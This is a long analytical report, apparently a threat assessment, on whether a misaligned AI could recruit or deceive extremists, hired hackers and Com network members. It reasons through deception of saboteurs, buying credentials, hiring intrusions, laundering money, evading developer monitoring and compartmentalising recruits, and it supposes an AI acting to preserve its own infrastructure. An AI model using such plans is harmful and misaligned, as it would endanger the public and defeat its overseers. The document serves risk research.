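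Neither generation is ideal for an AI looking for knowing allies. Members of the older networks are more firmly committed to collapse, but they are suspicious of newcomers and would probably want to know who was writing to them. The younger ones are easier to reach, but many are only weakly committed to the doctrine.

### What accelerationists say about AI

Militant accelerationists are easy to confuse with supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement in the technology industry that wants faster AI development because it expects AI to greatly benefit civilisation. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes the movement's dispute with people who want to slow AI down. Effective accelerationists' enthusiasm for AI is not evidence of what neo-Nazis think of it.

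Neo-Nazi accelerationists use AI. In *Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination*, Borgonovo (2024) studied a loose collective on Telegram and found two channels devoted to AI-generated images, which together had posted nearly 8,000 pictures. Some users also modified language models to remove their safety limits. One channel published a model's review of an accelerationist manifesto, and the review was short enough to spread more easily than the original. Another posted a chatbot's answers to questions about explosives.

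Borgonovo also reports that accelerationist manifestos call for using every technology that could lead to collapse and a race war. This is the closest published research comes to showing accelerationists welcoming AI. But they welcome it as a tool under their own control, and could use it for propaganda without wanting a machine that pursues its own aims. Hardly anyone has studied whether some of them would also want such a machine, so it would be wrong to conclude that none do.

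Members of the collective justify using any available tool by citing Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology between 1978 and 1995. Others take his hostility to technology literally. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) explains that anti-technology extremists see technology as a single system of interdependent parts, and AI as its most powerful current symbol. They therefore attack data centres and electricity grids, hoping to bring down the whole system, and sometimes attack people who represent it.

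*War Against Technology*, a second article by Lubrano (2026), lists recent cases. In November 2025, anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, France. Early in 2026, another anarchist network burned power cables in Berlin, cutting off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The network gave AI's demand for electricity as one of its reasons. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He was reportedly carrying a document about the dangers AI poses to human existence. If fear of those dangers was his motive, he was trying to stop the kind of AI that people in this field worry about.

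Most of these attackers were anarchists or had no clear affiliation, so we can learn little about neo-Nazis from them. The main link to the far right is eco-fascists, who combine racism with a wish to restore a supposed natural order. Lubrano mentions eco-fascists only briefly, in connection with attacks on 5G phone networks in several countries.

Abrams's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* argues that hostility to technology also influenced the San Diego attackers. Both cited Kaczynski as an inspiration, and one called for the sabotage of industry, which is reasonable evidence of general hostility to industrial society. Her evidence of hostility to AI is much weaker, and consists mainly of a common slang term for poor AI-generated content, which plenty of people use without wanting to destroy anything. She acknowledges that technology was not the attackers' main target.

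The two attitudes are compatible, since someone can make propaganda with an image generator and still hope that the data centre running it burns down. But hostility to AI may be growing faster than any admiration for it. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, argues that researchers have concentrated on how extremists use AI and neglected the grievances that AI itself creates, for example by disrupting work.

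### Where their goals would conflict with an AI's

A misaligned AI might want disorder for a time, perhaps to keep its developers or the authorities too busy to shut it down. That disorder would suit people who want collapse, but their longer-term aims could differ sharply from the AI's. The table simplifies the aims of both, and its last row assumes an AI that needs to keep running to achieve its goal.

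| | Power, chips and networks | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Racial accelerationist | Targets for attack | A whites-only society |
| Anti-technology extremist | The enemy itself | Life without modern technology |
| Person who wants only destruction | No reason to spare them | Nothing in particular |
| Misaligned AI | Needed to survive | Whatever serves its goal |

The conflict over infrastructure depends on how far the disorder goes. A riot or a short local blackout might do an AI little harm, since data centres usually have backup generators and the system could have copies elsewhere. A collapse that stopped fuel deliveries, repairs and chip production would eventually shut it down. The AI would therefore need the disorder to stop before that point, while its human allies would want it to continue.

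This objection would not apply to every AI. A system whose only goal was to cause damage might have no reason to preserve itself. One that could run its own power stations and factories could survive society's collapse, but by then it would need human recruits much less.

The conflict over what follows a collapse is harder to avoid. Racial accelerationists want white people to rule afterward, and an AI that took control would leave them as powerless as everyone else. Some might still accept its help, believing that the collapse would destroy the AI too and leave them in charge. This would be unlikely to work, because an AI capable of bringing down a modern state could probably also defeat small groups of armed neo-Nazis. People who want humanity to disappear have less reason to object to an AI taking control, but they are a different group, and probably a very small one.

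These conflicts protect against a knowing alliance far better than against deception. An AI posing as a human accelerationist would not have to reveal what it wanted after the collapse. It might not have to change the aims of the person it was deceiving either. For example, a saboteur who hates all AI could serve one AI's interests by burning down a data centre that belonged to that AI's rival.

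## Scattered Spider and hired intrusion

Scattered Spider is a cybersecurity company's name for a shifting set of hackers from the Com who break into large companies, usually by deceiving the staff. They work with other criminals and share the proceeds. They want money and fame, so they would not need to share the aims of an AI that hired them or wish for anyone's destruction.

Scattered Spider has no fixed membership. When a London court sentenced two hackers in July 2026, prosecutors said it was more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026). The National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London* nevertheless calls both men leading members. The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026) points out that the Crown Prosecution Service said only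 that the men had claimed at various times to belong. The security company Group-IB, cited in Realtid's *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort*, describes several small groups that share tools and methods but often work independently.

Group-IB's description fits the evidence best, and it means a client could not hire "Scattered Spider" as a whole. He would have to find a few people who could do the job, and they might never have worked with the hackers behind the famous attacks. It also makes attribution less certain, because other criminals can copy the methods and use the name.

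### How the hackers get into companies

The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the bureau and its partners in several countries updated in July 2025, describes hackers who pose as company employees and persuade an IT help desk to give them access to an account. They also pose as the help desk to deceive employees. They study the company and its staff beforehand, and may phone several times before they succeed. According to Security Point Break's *Scotsman pleads guilty in $8 million crypto theft* (2026), Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the hackers imitated the way a particular employee spoke.

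The attack on Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, followed this pattern. Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, then 18 and 17, broke into its systems on 31 August 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Selfish Bravado" Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (2026) reports that they began with incomplete login details from criminal marketplaces and needed several attempts to get an account's security check reset. They worked up to 16 hours a day, Jubair in his parents' flat and Flowers at his grandmother's home.

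The TfL hackers had technical skill as well as the ability to talk. Once inside, they gave themselves wider powers over TfL's systems, and the prosecutor called them "highly skilled with computers". The FBI's advisory describes other hackers who searched a company's internal messages to learn whether anyone had noticed them, and joined calls where staff discussed how to remove them.

### Ransomware partners and merged brands

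Some of these hackers use ransomware built by another group. DragonForce, for example, lets affiliates use its software and takes 20% of any ransom, according to Co-op News' *UK retail co-ops face up to the rising cyber-crime threat*. The affiliates break into the companies themselves. It is less clear how the members of a crew divide their share.

According to IET's *M&S and Co-op cyber attack costs could reach £440m*, Scattered Spider used DragonForce's tools to carry out the 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, and DragonForce's representatives publicly claimed responsibility. The FBI is more cautious and attributes its information about the partnership to "trusted third parties".

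In August 2025 Scattered Spider joined forces with ShinyHunters and Lapsus$, two groups known for data theft and extortion, according to The Hacker News' *Scattered Spider Hacker Gets 10 Years, $13M Restitution* (2025). An executive at the security company ZeroFox told the site that groups often combine when police pressure increases, and that the combined group can be more versatile and dangerous. Their membership already overlapped before the merger. Jubair, for example, was convicted in 2023 of hacking and blackmailing the chipmaker Nvidia as part of Lapsus$.

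Computer Crime Research Center's *Alleged ShinyHunters Hacker 'Rey' Detained in Jordan, Reportedly Cooperating With FBI* describes the combined brand, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, as a loose collective whose members claim ties to all three groups. According to LBC's *Cyber attacks*, ShinyHunters said it attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover with the other two groups in 2025. Such a claim is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, because a feared name helps in demanding a ransom and anyone in the collective can use it.

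### Losses and sentences

The table lists the main cases and their legal outcomes as of late November 2026.

| Attack | Reported cost | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and cryptocurrency theft, 2021–2023 | Over $11.6 million stolen | Five people sentenced, to between two and ten years |
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | About $100 million | Charges reported, no clear conviction |
| Transport for London, 2024 | £29 million, plus £10 million in lost income | Two men sentenced to five and a half years each |
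| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | £131.3 million in costs, plus lost profit | Four arrests in July 2025 |
| Co-op, 2025 | £107 million in profit | The same four arrests |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Over $220 million | One suspect detained in Jordan |

The first case ended on 17 November 2026, when a US judge sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Scot, to six years. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) says that he and others sent hundreds of text messages to employees of at least a dozen companies, pretending to be the employer or one of its suppliers. They then stole cryptocurrency from individuals. Noah Urban of Florida received the longest sentence in the case, ten years, and a judge ordered him to pay $13 million to victims.

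The attack on the casino company MGM Resorts in September 2023 disabled hotel room keys and slot machines. The same campaign also hit MGM's rival Caesars Entertainment, according to ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM*. Martin (2026) writes in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* that prosecutors also charged Buchanan and the other four over the MGM attack. But the conspiracy in Buchanan's plea agreement ended in April 2023, five months before the attack, so his sentence should not be counted as a conviction for it.

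In April 2025, hackers attacked Marks & Spencer, which had to suspend online clothing orders for about seven weeks. The company soon estimated that the attack would reduce operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings, according to Insurance Journal's *M&S First-Half Profit Hammered by Impact of Cyber Hack* (2025). That estimate seems to have been about right. Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. Without £100 million from insurers, it would have fallen by about £310 million. Adjusted profit also excludes £131.3 million of costs related to the attack.

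The Co-op (2026), which restricted its systems to contain the attack, estimates that it lost £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. In 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies major cyber events, estimated that the attacks on the Co-op and Marks & Spencer cost between £270 million and £440 million in total. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*, the Centre's estimate included losses to suppliers and franchisees. The two companies' own figures now add up to almost £550 million, so the Centre's range was probably too low, although the attack may not explain all of the fall in Marks & Spencer's profit.

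*UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the retail attacks. Their arrest does not establish that any of them took part.

The TfL attack made 148 systems inoperable. The National Crime Agency estimates that shutting down the whole transport network could have cost the British economy up to £56 billion, while the Crown Prosecution Service says only that the cost could have been billions. TfL prevented a full shutdown by disconnecting its own systems. Three days after the attack ended, police arrested Flowers at home and found him in the middle of attacks on two American healthcare organisations.

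Jubair still faces charges in the United States, where a complaint made public in New Jersey in September 2025 accuses him of computer fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. According to CyberScoop's *Leading members of Scattered Spider sentenced in UK to 66 months*, US authorities allege that he took part in at least 120 attacks. *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another suspect, a teenager, arrived in the United States in the summer of 2026 to face hacking charges.

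Police have also pursued ShinyHunters. MeriTalk's *FBI Announces Another Arrest in ShinyHunters Investigation* reports that an alleged leader was arrested in the Netherlands in September 2026, a suspected member was detained in Jordan on 3 October and the FBI made a further arrest that month. The FBI alleges that the man in the Netherlands and his associates broke into more than 140 organisations and extorted at least $70 million after the start of 2025. The suspect in Jordan, whom investigators also link to the Jaguar Land Rover attack, is reportedly helping them find other members.

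The National Crime Agency says that its action against Jubair and Flowers "effectively halted" Scattered Spider's criminal activity, though it accepts that other criminals may keep using the name. Microsoft agreed that the arrests had seriously weakened the group. This may be true of the people around the two men, but it is weaker evidence that hackers with similar skills have become scarce. In autumn 2026 ShinyHunters claimed to have hacked the fashion chain H&M, which had found no sign of a breach. The online retailer Asos confirmed that an intruder had obtained customers' data. A client looking for hackers would probably still find some, but would also be more likely than before to find one who was talking to the police.

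### What an AI with money could buy

Stolen login details would probably be the easiest thing for an AI to buy. The FBI's advisory says that Scattered Spider hackers sometimes buy employees' credentials on illicit marketplaces, where a seller has little reason to ask who the buyer is. An AI that controlled some cryptocurrency could use the same markets. But buying login details may not be enough. In the TfL case, Jubair and Flowers had incomplete details and still had to deceive someone before they could use them.

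An AI might pay a person to make these calls. A practised caller can improvise when an employee becomes suspicious, and may know how people in a particular country or industry speak. But AI systems can now hold spoken conversations themselves, so a human caller is less useful than when Microsoft described these calls in 2023. A human would be most useful against a company whose checks synthetic speech could not pass.

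TfL used such a check after the attack, making all 27,000 employees come to an office to have their passwords reset. Nobody can pass that kind of check by phone, so an AI trying to defeat it would need a person in the building, either a dishonest employee or someone who could impersonate one. The hackers who attacked TfL from their bedrooms would not have been much help, but the Com also has people who do physical jobs for money.

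An AI might also need help to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The US complaint against Jubair alleges a money-laundering conspiracy, and British police arrested the four retail suspects partly on suspicion of money laundering, so people in these circles may know how to do this or whom to ask. How much an AI would need their help depends on what it wanted to buy. Some suppliers of computing services accept cryptocurrency, but renting a building normally requires a bank account and a person with identity documents.

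Criminal sales of passwords and ransomware are much better documented than sales of made-to-order intrusions. In the cases above, the hackers seem to have chosen their own targets and kept most of what they made. DragonForce was their supplier and did not hire them. To get access to one particular company, an AI would have to ask for something less common and offer the hackers enough to make it worthwhile.

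The FBI's allegations about ShinyHunters give a very rough idea of the price of a hired intrusion. If the group collected $70 million from 140 organisations, it averaged about $500,000 from each, though some victims probably paid nothing and others much more. A client who wanted the hackers to give up the chance of a ransom might have to offer a similar sum. He could pay far less if he let them extort the company as usual and asked only for a copy of the data, but then the company would know about the break-in.

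### Why hackers might accept such a client

Hackers who steal for profit would probably not find an anonymous customer strange if he paid on time. They could help an AI without knowing it, even though they knew they were committing a crime.

Some would also do it for the attention. The judge in the TfL case accepted that Jubair and Flowers were "primarily motivated by selfish bravado", and they had streamed part of the attack to a live audience. An AI could appeal to this motive by suggesting a famous target, and might then have to pay them very little.

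A client with dangerous aims would mainly need hackers who did not care about the consequences. Jubair and Flowers admitted being reckless about the risk of serious damage to human welfare, which is different from wanting it. Flowers also threatened to lock the systems of the American healthcare organisations, and acknowledged in a chat that this "might kill some 90-year-old on life support". Nothing in the case suggests that he wanted society to collapse, but he seems to have been willing to risk a stranger's life for a much smaller goal.

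Other hackers might refuse, because an attack on a hospital or a power grid brings more police attention than stealing customer records and may not bring more money. Two reckless teenagers are too few to show how common such indifference is among people with their skills.

### What an AI could do without them

The case for an AI hiring hackers is weaker than it was a few years ago. In April and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that the most capable models had completed long simulated attacks on computer networks without human help. An AI with that ability could move through a company's systems itself, working for longer than 16 hours a day and without sharing its plans with anyone.

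A developer may train its model to refuse users' requests for help with hacking, but that training would not necessarily restrain a misaligned model pursuing its own aim. Such a model would still face obstacles, including the target company's defences, any monitoring by the developer, and tasks that depend on someone trusting a human. For those tasks, a dishonest employee or a cleaner with a key could be more useful to the AI than a skilled hacker.

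To hire a crew, the AI would still need money that nobody was monitoring and a way to win the hackers' trust. Hackers in the Com rob one another, so they might see a newcomer with a large balance more as a target than as a customer. The AI could not easily recover stolen money, and a hacker who guessed it was an AI could blackmail it.

Hired intrusion would be easier for an AI to check than hired violence. An AI that pays for access can immediately test whether the login works, whereas someone who orders a shooting from abroad may learn only from the news that the gunman went to the wrong flat. This makes intrusion easier to buy at a distance, provided the hackers keep quiet about the job. People who stream their crimes to an audience may be unable to do that.

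## Why these networks keep secrets badly

Members of 764 and similar groups gain standing by showing other people the harm they have done, so they constantly produce evidence against themselves. This makes the groups poor partners for anyone, human or AI, who needs to keep a long plan secret. Their poor secrecy protects much less against a single attack.

### How the groups get exposed

The recordings are the most obvious weakness. Police caught the Borås attacker within hours because people reported his livestream. The boy who carried out the Hässelby stabbing filmed most of his attacks, according to HOPE not hate's *State of Hate 2025* (2025), and ISD adds that he shared footage with 764 members on Telegram. Yet he remained free for two months after his first known stabbing. A recording exposes an attacker only if someone who sees it reports it, and people in a closed chat may not.

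Rivals are more willing to expose people, and members of the Com routinely publish their enemies' personal details. The clearest example of how this affects a criminal business comes from outside the Com. Hackread's *Rival Hackers Dox Alleged Operators of Lumma Stealer* describes a campaign in late 2025 in which rival criminals published the personal details of five people who allegedly ran Lumma Stealer, a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The program's observed activity then fell sharply.

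Leaders also make enemies of their own followers. *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network* describes members using extortion and doxing to keep control, and trading victims as a punishment. Fear keeps many of these people quiet, but each is a potential witness. The Hässelby boy told the authorities which older member had allegedly blackmailed him. *Chasing Clout* reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 260 tips linked to 764 in 2023 and 1,100 in part of 2024. Victims, relatives and friends sent more than half of these tips, whereas most of the centre's tips on other subjects come from online platforms and police.

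When groups split, former allies still know each other's accounts and crimes. No Lives Matter renounced 764 in May 2024, but the break did not last. *Nihilism and Misanthropy Unleashed* describes a manifesto that a Telegram channel released in both groups' names on 13 September 2024. It listed five members by screen name, two of them apparently leaders. Police arrested one of the five the same day over the Hässelby attack. The list probably did not lead them to him, but it gave investigators the group's own statement that he was a member.

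The split was shallow partly because members care more about their ties to particular people than about relations between groups, as ISD notes. Other splits have produced new groups with little protection. *1378, Part 1*, an account by the pseudonymous investigator bxwrites, describes people leaving 764 to found their own versions in the hope of becoming notorious. One of these, 1378, was the most sadistic splinter the investigator's team had come across and also the easiest to dismantle. The team was describing its own success, so this is weak evidence about splinters in general.

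Chat logs have exposed far more people at once. In March 2024, reporters from Wired, Der Spiegel, Recorder and The Washington Post published stories based on millions of messages from more than 50 Discord and Telegram groups, according to Krebs on Security. HOPE not hate used Telegram messages to link Cameron Finnigan, the British 764 member, to No Lives Matter.

Some leaders do take secrecy seriously. *Blood, Betrayal, and Branding*, an analysis of leaked archives from three 764 cells, found that leaders divided members into cells, restricted what newcomers could see and tested people before trusting them. One member said it took him a year to join. The leaders required people to commit crimes, which they believed police officers and journalists would not do. The archives leaked anyway, but the leaders had discussed setting up decoy groups, so some of what outsiders have read may have been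 meant for them to see. The archives identify people mostly by screen name, so a group's plans can become public while the planners remain unknown.

Some leaders test newcomers poorly. Michail Chkhikvishvili of Maniac Murder Cult urged an undercover FBI employee to carry out bombings. Even good entry tests don't protect a group against a trusted member who later changes sides. The suspected ShinyHunters member in Jordan is reportedly helping investigators find his associates. Someone facing decades in prison has a strong reason to cooperate, and a 764 member's phone may contain the group's archive.

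### Control against secrecy

Groups that value secrecy much more than 764 does also keep records that endanger them. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes the underlying problem in his book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*: the tools that let leaders control their members also make the group easier to find. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) explains why leaders accept the risk.

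A leader cannot watch an operative at work. If an attack fails, only a record of the operative's earlier work helps the leader judge whether laziness, dishonesty or bad luck was to blame. Recruits are scarce and recruiting is risky, so the leader cannot dismiss everyone who disappoints him. He needs milder punishments, which also depend on remembering who did what. Leaders often die or go to prison, and the group then loses that memory unless someone has written it down or passed it on.

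In Shapiro and Siegel's mathematical model, a leader with only a few operatives can do better by sometimes giving work to someone he knows is worse, because an operative who knows he will always be chosen has little reason to keep trying. This helps explain why covert groups keep unreliable members, who may also be the most likely to give them away.

Researchers tested the argument against 90 memoirs by members of terrorist organisations active since 1880. Fifty-seven described significant problems caused by members wanting different things, and 25 mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. The second figure is probably too low, since memoir writers tend to leave out paperwork. In one al-Qaeda dispute, the military commander rebuked an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for plane tickets, spent 40,000 and kept the rest. In 1986 French police found a large cache of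 the Basque separatist group ETA's papers in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used it to plan damaging raids. The next year, French police caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart of the organisation.

In 764, a recording of a crime serves as proof of what a member did, much as an expense report showed al-Qaeda's leaders how an operative had spent their money. An expense report needs only one reader, but a recording earns a member clout only if other members see it. A leader could demand that followers send proof only to him, but that would deny many of them the recognition they joined for.

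Some extremists try to avoid the dilemma through leaderless resistance, in which people act independently and have no organisation to betray. *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (Nefriana, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the theory that successful groups need leaders to maintain loyalty and discipline. Leaderless resistance might suit someone who wants violence of any kind, but it would be little use for a plan that needs several people to act at the right time.

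### How quickly a shared secret fails

The more people know a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to reveal it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models this mathematically to test claims such as a faked Moon landing. Grimes assumed that conspirators generally try to keep quiet, that any one leak exposes the whole plan, and that leaks are independent.

A simpler version uses the same assumptions. Suppose each of n members has a chance p of exposing the plan within a year. Each one then keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If the members' chances are independent, these probabilities can be multiplied, so the secret survives the year with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, that is about 60% for 10 people and 8% for 50. For a plan lasting t years, the probability is (1 − p)^(nt), which makes time as important as numbers:

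| People who know | One month, p = 5% | One year, p = 5% | One month, p = 30% | One year, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 94% | 49% |
| 10 | 96% | 60% | 74% | 3% |
| 50 | 81% | 8% | 23% | Almost zero |

Both values of p are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the rate for the Com. The higher value might suit a group whose members boast a lot.

Grimes's own formula gives a different answer. For a constant number of conspirators, he puts the chance that the secret survives for t years at e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^n)). At p = 5%, this gives about 67% for 10 people and 40% for 50 after one year. The formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks. That chance cannot exceed one, so the formula never puts the chance of secrecy after a year below about 37%, however many people know. The error is small when leaks are rare, but for a talkative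 group the formula greatly overstates the chance of secrecy. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measures time in weeks, which brings his formula close to the simpler one.

He estimated p from three exposed scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The results ranged from about four in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people would have a 95% chance of keeping a secret for five years. Grimes deliberately counted far more people than probably knew, which lowers his estimates. He also acknowledges that they may be too high, because he could only study conspiracies that had failed. Rates based on government employees are also a poor guide to teenagers whose friends reward them for talking.

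The assumption of independence fails because 50 people in one chat share a single archive. If a leak of that archive were the only danger, and had a 5% chance each year, the secret would have a 95% chance of surviving the year, not 8%. But a leak would expose all 50 people at once, and perhaps other groups too. *Nefarious Maniac Kult (NMK)*, a profile of one Com group, reports that the group's membership overlaps heavily with those of 764, No Lives Matter and several others.

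One exposure can also make others more likely. After an arrest, the remaining members may hurry to cooperate with investigators before someone else does. Grimes considers a similar effect, in which the rapid removal of conspirators causes panic and makes everyone left more likely to expose the secret. Shared guilt may instead keep members quiet, because anyone who talks has to admit his own crimes.

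Members also differ in how careful they are. If nine people each have a 1% chance of exposing a plan within a year and a tenth has a 41% chance, the average is 5%, but the plan has a 54% chance of staying secret for the year, compared with 60% if all ten had a 5% chance. The formula is therefore more useful for showing why group size and time matter than for predicting when a particular group will fail.

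### One director and many separate recruits

A director could avoid some of these problems by speaking to each recruit separately and never letting them meet. Recruits who do not know about each other cannot compete for rank or publish each other's names. If police arrest one, he can describe only his own task and conversations.

With 50 such recruits and p = 5%, the police would uncover two or three of them a year on average, and the other tasks could continue. But the chance that all 50 go undetected for the year is only 8%. Keeping recruits apart therefore protects each task much better than it protects the secret that someone is directing people at all. How much the director loses after the first arrest depends on whether investigators can connect that recruit's messages to anyone else's.

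Removing rivals does not stop a recruit from telling other people. Ronndog Keefe, the New Zealand man who wanted to carry out a mass stabbing, repeatedly told a young woman in the United States that he wanted to commit a mass-casualty attack, and she alerted the authorities. Recruits may also confess under questioning, as the Borås attacker did when he described the pressure on him. Police also searched his devices and found propaganda from several groups.

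The director would also face Shapiro's dilemma. He would need a photograph, a video or a news report to check most physical acts. A recording would leave evidence on the recruit's phone, and a recruit who wants clout might show it to someone else. Waiting for the news would avoid this, but leave the director unsure who did what.

### Short attacks and uncaught offenders

A stabbing takes minutes and may need only one attacker and one person urging him on. Even at p = 30%, two people have a 94% chance of keeping a secret for a month. Boasting afterwards may get the attacker arrested, but too late to help the victim, and a director who does not care about his recruits may lose very little from the arrest.

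Exposure can even help the group. ISD found that the Hässelby attacker became a celebrity in 764 circles after his arrest and that people regularly shared videos of his attacks. Clifford has often seen people tied to these groups brag that the authorities now rank them as a threat alongside Islamic State. Poor secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle to plans that need many people or many months, such as a coordinated series of attacks, but only a weak obstacle to isolated violence.

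Arrests also reveal only the people who were caught. The count of arrests across the Com is 295, while *Chasing Clout* found about 12,000 unique accounts in 78 Telegram extortion groups in 2024 alone. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one person can run many accounts and some accounts belong to victims. But they are not evidence that most offenders get caught, and the most discreet offenders would be the least likely to appear in court records.

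Leaked chats and tips from families partly correct for this, since they record how people behave whether or not police ever identify them. They suggest that showing off is normal in these groups, not just among those who get arrested, though they also hint that quieter members exist. In the archives that *Blood, Betrayal, and Branding* examined, one leader warned that producing material did not prove loyalty and said he relied on a small circle he fully trusted. A director who needed secrecy would want people from that circle, but they would probably also be the hardest for a stranger to win over.

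## Stochastic terrorism and the problem of proving cause

Stochastic terrorism is the idea that hostile public messages make attacks by unknown individuals more likely, even though nobody can predict any single attack. "Stochastic" means random in a way that statistics can describe. Someone who directs an attack remotely has to exchange messages with the attacker, but a broadcaster does not, and may never learn the attacker's name. The two attackers whose writings mentioned Michail Chkhikvishvili, the leader of the Maniac Murder Cult, fit this idea better than they fit remote direction.

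### From insurance risk to blame

The term goes back to the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who used the heading "A stochastic terrorism model" in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (Woo, 2002). Woo wrote the article to help insurers price terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He compared terrorism to earthquakes. Seismologists cannot predict when and where the next large earthquake in California will happen, but an analyst can estimate the yearly risk of loss to a set of buildings there.

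In Woo's simplest model, major attacks succeed at a rate of U per year while security is relaxed. Each success brings in strict security, which prevents further major attacks while it lasts and relaxes at a rate of V per year. Over the long run, major attacks succeed UV/(U + V) times a year. If U is 1 and V is 0.5, that means one successful attack every three years on average.

The model does not include a speaker who inspires attacks. Elsewhere in the article, Woo wrote that calls to jihad on radio, television and the internet might motivate people with no long history of extremist ties, but he did not describe those speakers as stochastic terrorists.

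*Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024), a critical study of the concept, traces that use mainly to a 2011 blog post by a pseudonymous writer, G2geek. The post defined stochastic terrorism as using mass communications to stir up "random lone wolves" to commit violence that is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". The stochastic terrorist was now the speaker rather than the attacker. A later post, *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies* (G2Geek, 2014), added that the speaker must act deliberately or recklessly, and acknowledged that the idea was not part of the law.

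The criminologists Hamm and Spaaij (2017) brought almost the same definition into academic work in *The Age of Lone Wolf Terrorism*. In 2021, Molly Amman, a lawyer, and Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, applied the term to Donald Trump's speech before the attack on the US Capitol that January. Their later chapter in *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (Amman and Meloy, 2025) connects stochastic terrorism to the psychology of large groups and of people who follow authoritarian leaders.

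Anyone who blames a speaker for an attack needs evidence that the speech helped cause it, whereas an insurer can use a forecast of attacks without knowing what causes them.

### The arithmetic of a million listeners

The argument has four steps:

- A message reaches a very large number of people.
- It slightly raises each listener's chance of carrying out an attack.
- Across so many people, the small increases add up, so an attack by one of them becomes likely.
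- Nobody can tell in advance which listener will attack.

Suppose a broadcaster has a million listeners, and each would have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year even if they had never heard him. On average, one of them would attack each year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

At this baseline, the chance that at least one listener will attack within a year is 63% even if the broadcasts have no effect. If the message doubles every listener's risk, the chance rises to 86%. A single year with an attack is therefore weak evidence that the broadcasts had an effect. With an audience this large, an attack would eventually be nearly certain even without the messages. The communication researcher Kurt Braddock, whom Angove quotes, may be right to call an eventual attack after such messages "a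 near certainty", but that would not show that the messages caused it.

A researcher could instead count attacks over many years. The table shows how many years they would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, using a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and assuming the baseline rate is already known.

| Effect on each listener's risk | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Years needed |
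|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | – |
| Up by a fifth | 1.2 | 70% | About 170 |
| Up by half | 1.5 | 78% | About 30 |
| Doubled | 2 | 86% | About 9 |

In the last row, nine years would bring an average of nine attacks without the message and 18 with it. The researcher would conclude that the message had an effect after counting 15 or more attacks, because a count that high would occur only about 4% of the time without the message. In practice, nobody knows the baseline. Estimating it from an equally long period before the broadcasts began would require about 18 years of data from before and 18 from after.

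Even this is optimistic, because attacks are not independent. Copycats make them cluster, so chance runs of attacks are more common. Major attacks, however, make further major attacks less likely, because each one brings tighter security. In Woo's model, with the values used above, doubling U would increase the number of major attacks by only a fifth.

Detecting an overall effect would also not establish who was responsible for any particular attack. If the message doubled the rate of attacks, about half of the later ones would have happened anyway, and the count alone could not show which ones.

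### Two attackers and one television host

The standard example is Byron Williams, who in 2010 set out to kill people at the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union in the San Francisco area. He shot at highway patrol officers who stopped him on the way. The Fox News host Glenn Beck had attacked the Tides Foundation on his programme 29 times in the previous 18 months. According to G2Geek, Williams called Beck his "schoolteacher". G2Geek also pointed to another Beck fan, who had killed three police officers in Pittsburgh in 2009, and thought that after a second case the broadcaster should be prosecuted.

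Williams's statements are good evidence that the programme influenced his choice of target, but weaker evidence that he would have stayed at home if he had never watched it, because a man already looking for an enemy might have found one elsewhere. Two cases do not settle the matter either, because with the illustrative figures above, an audience of a million would produce two attackers in two years even if the programme had no effect.

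To do better, a researcher would need to compare viewers with non-viewers who were otherwise similar, because people choose programmes that suit their existing views. A more basic difficulty, described in the 2020 paper *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists*, is that lone-actor attacks are so rare that meaningful statistical analysis is hard.

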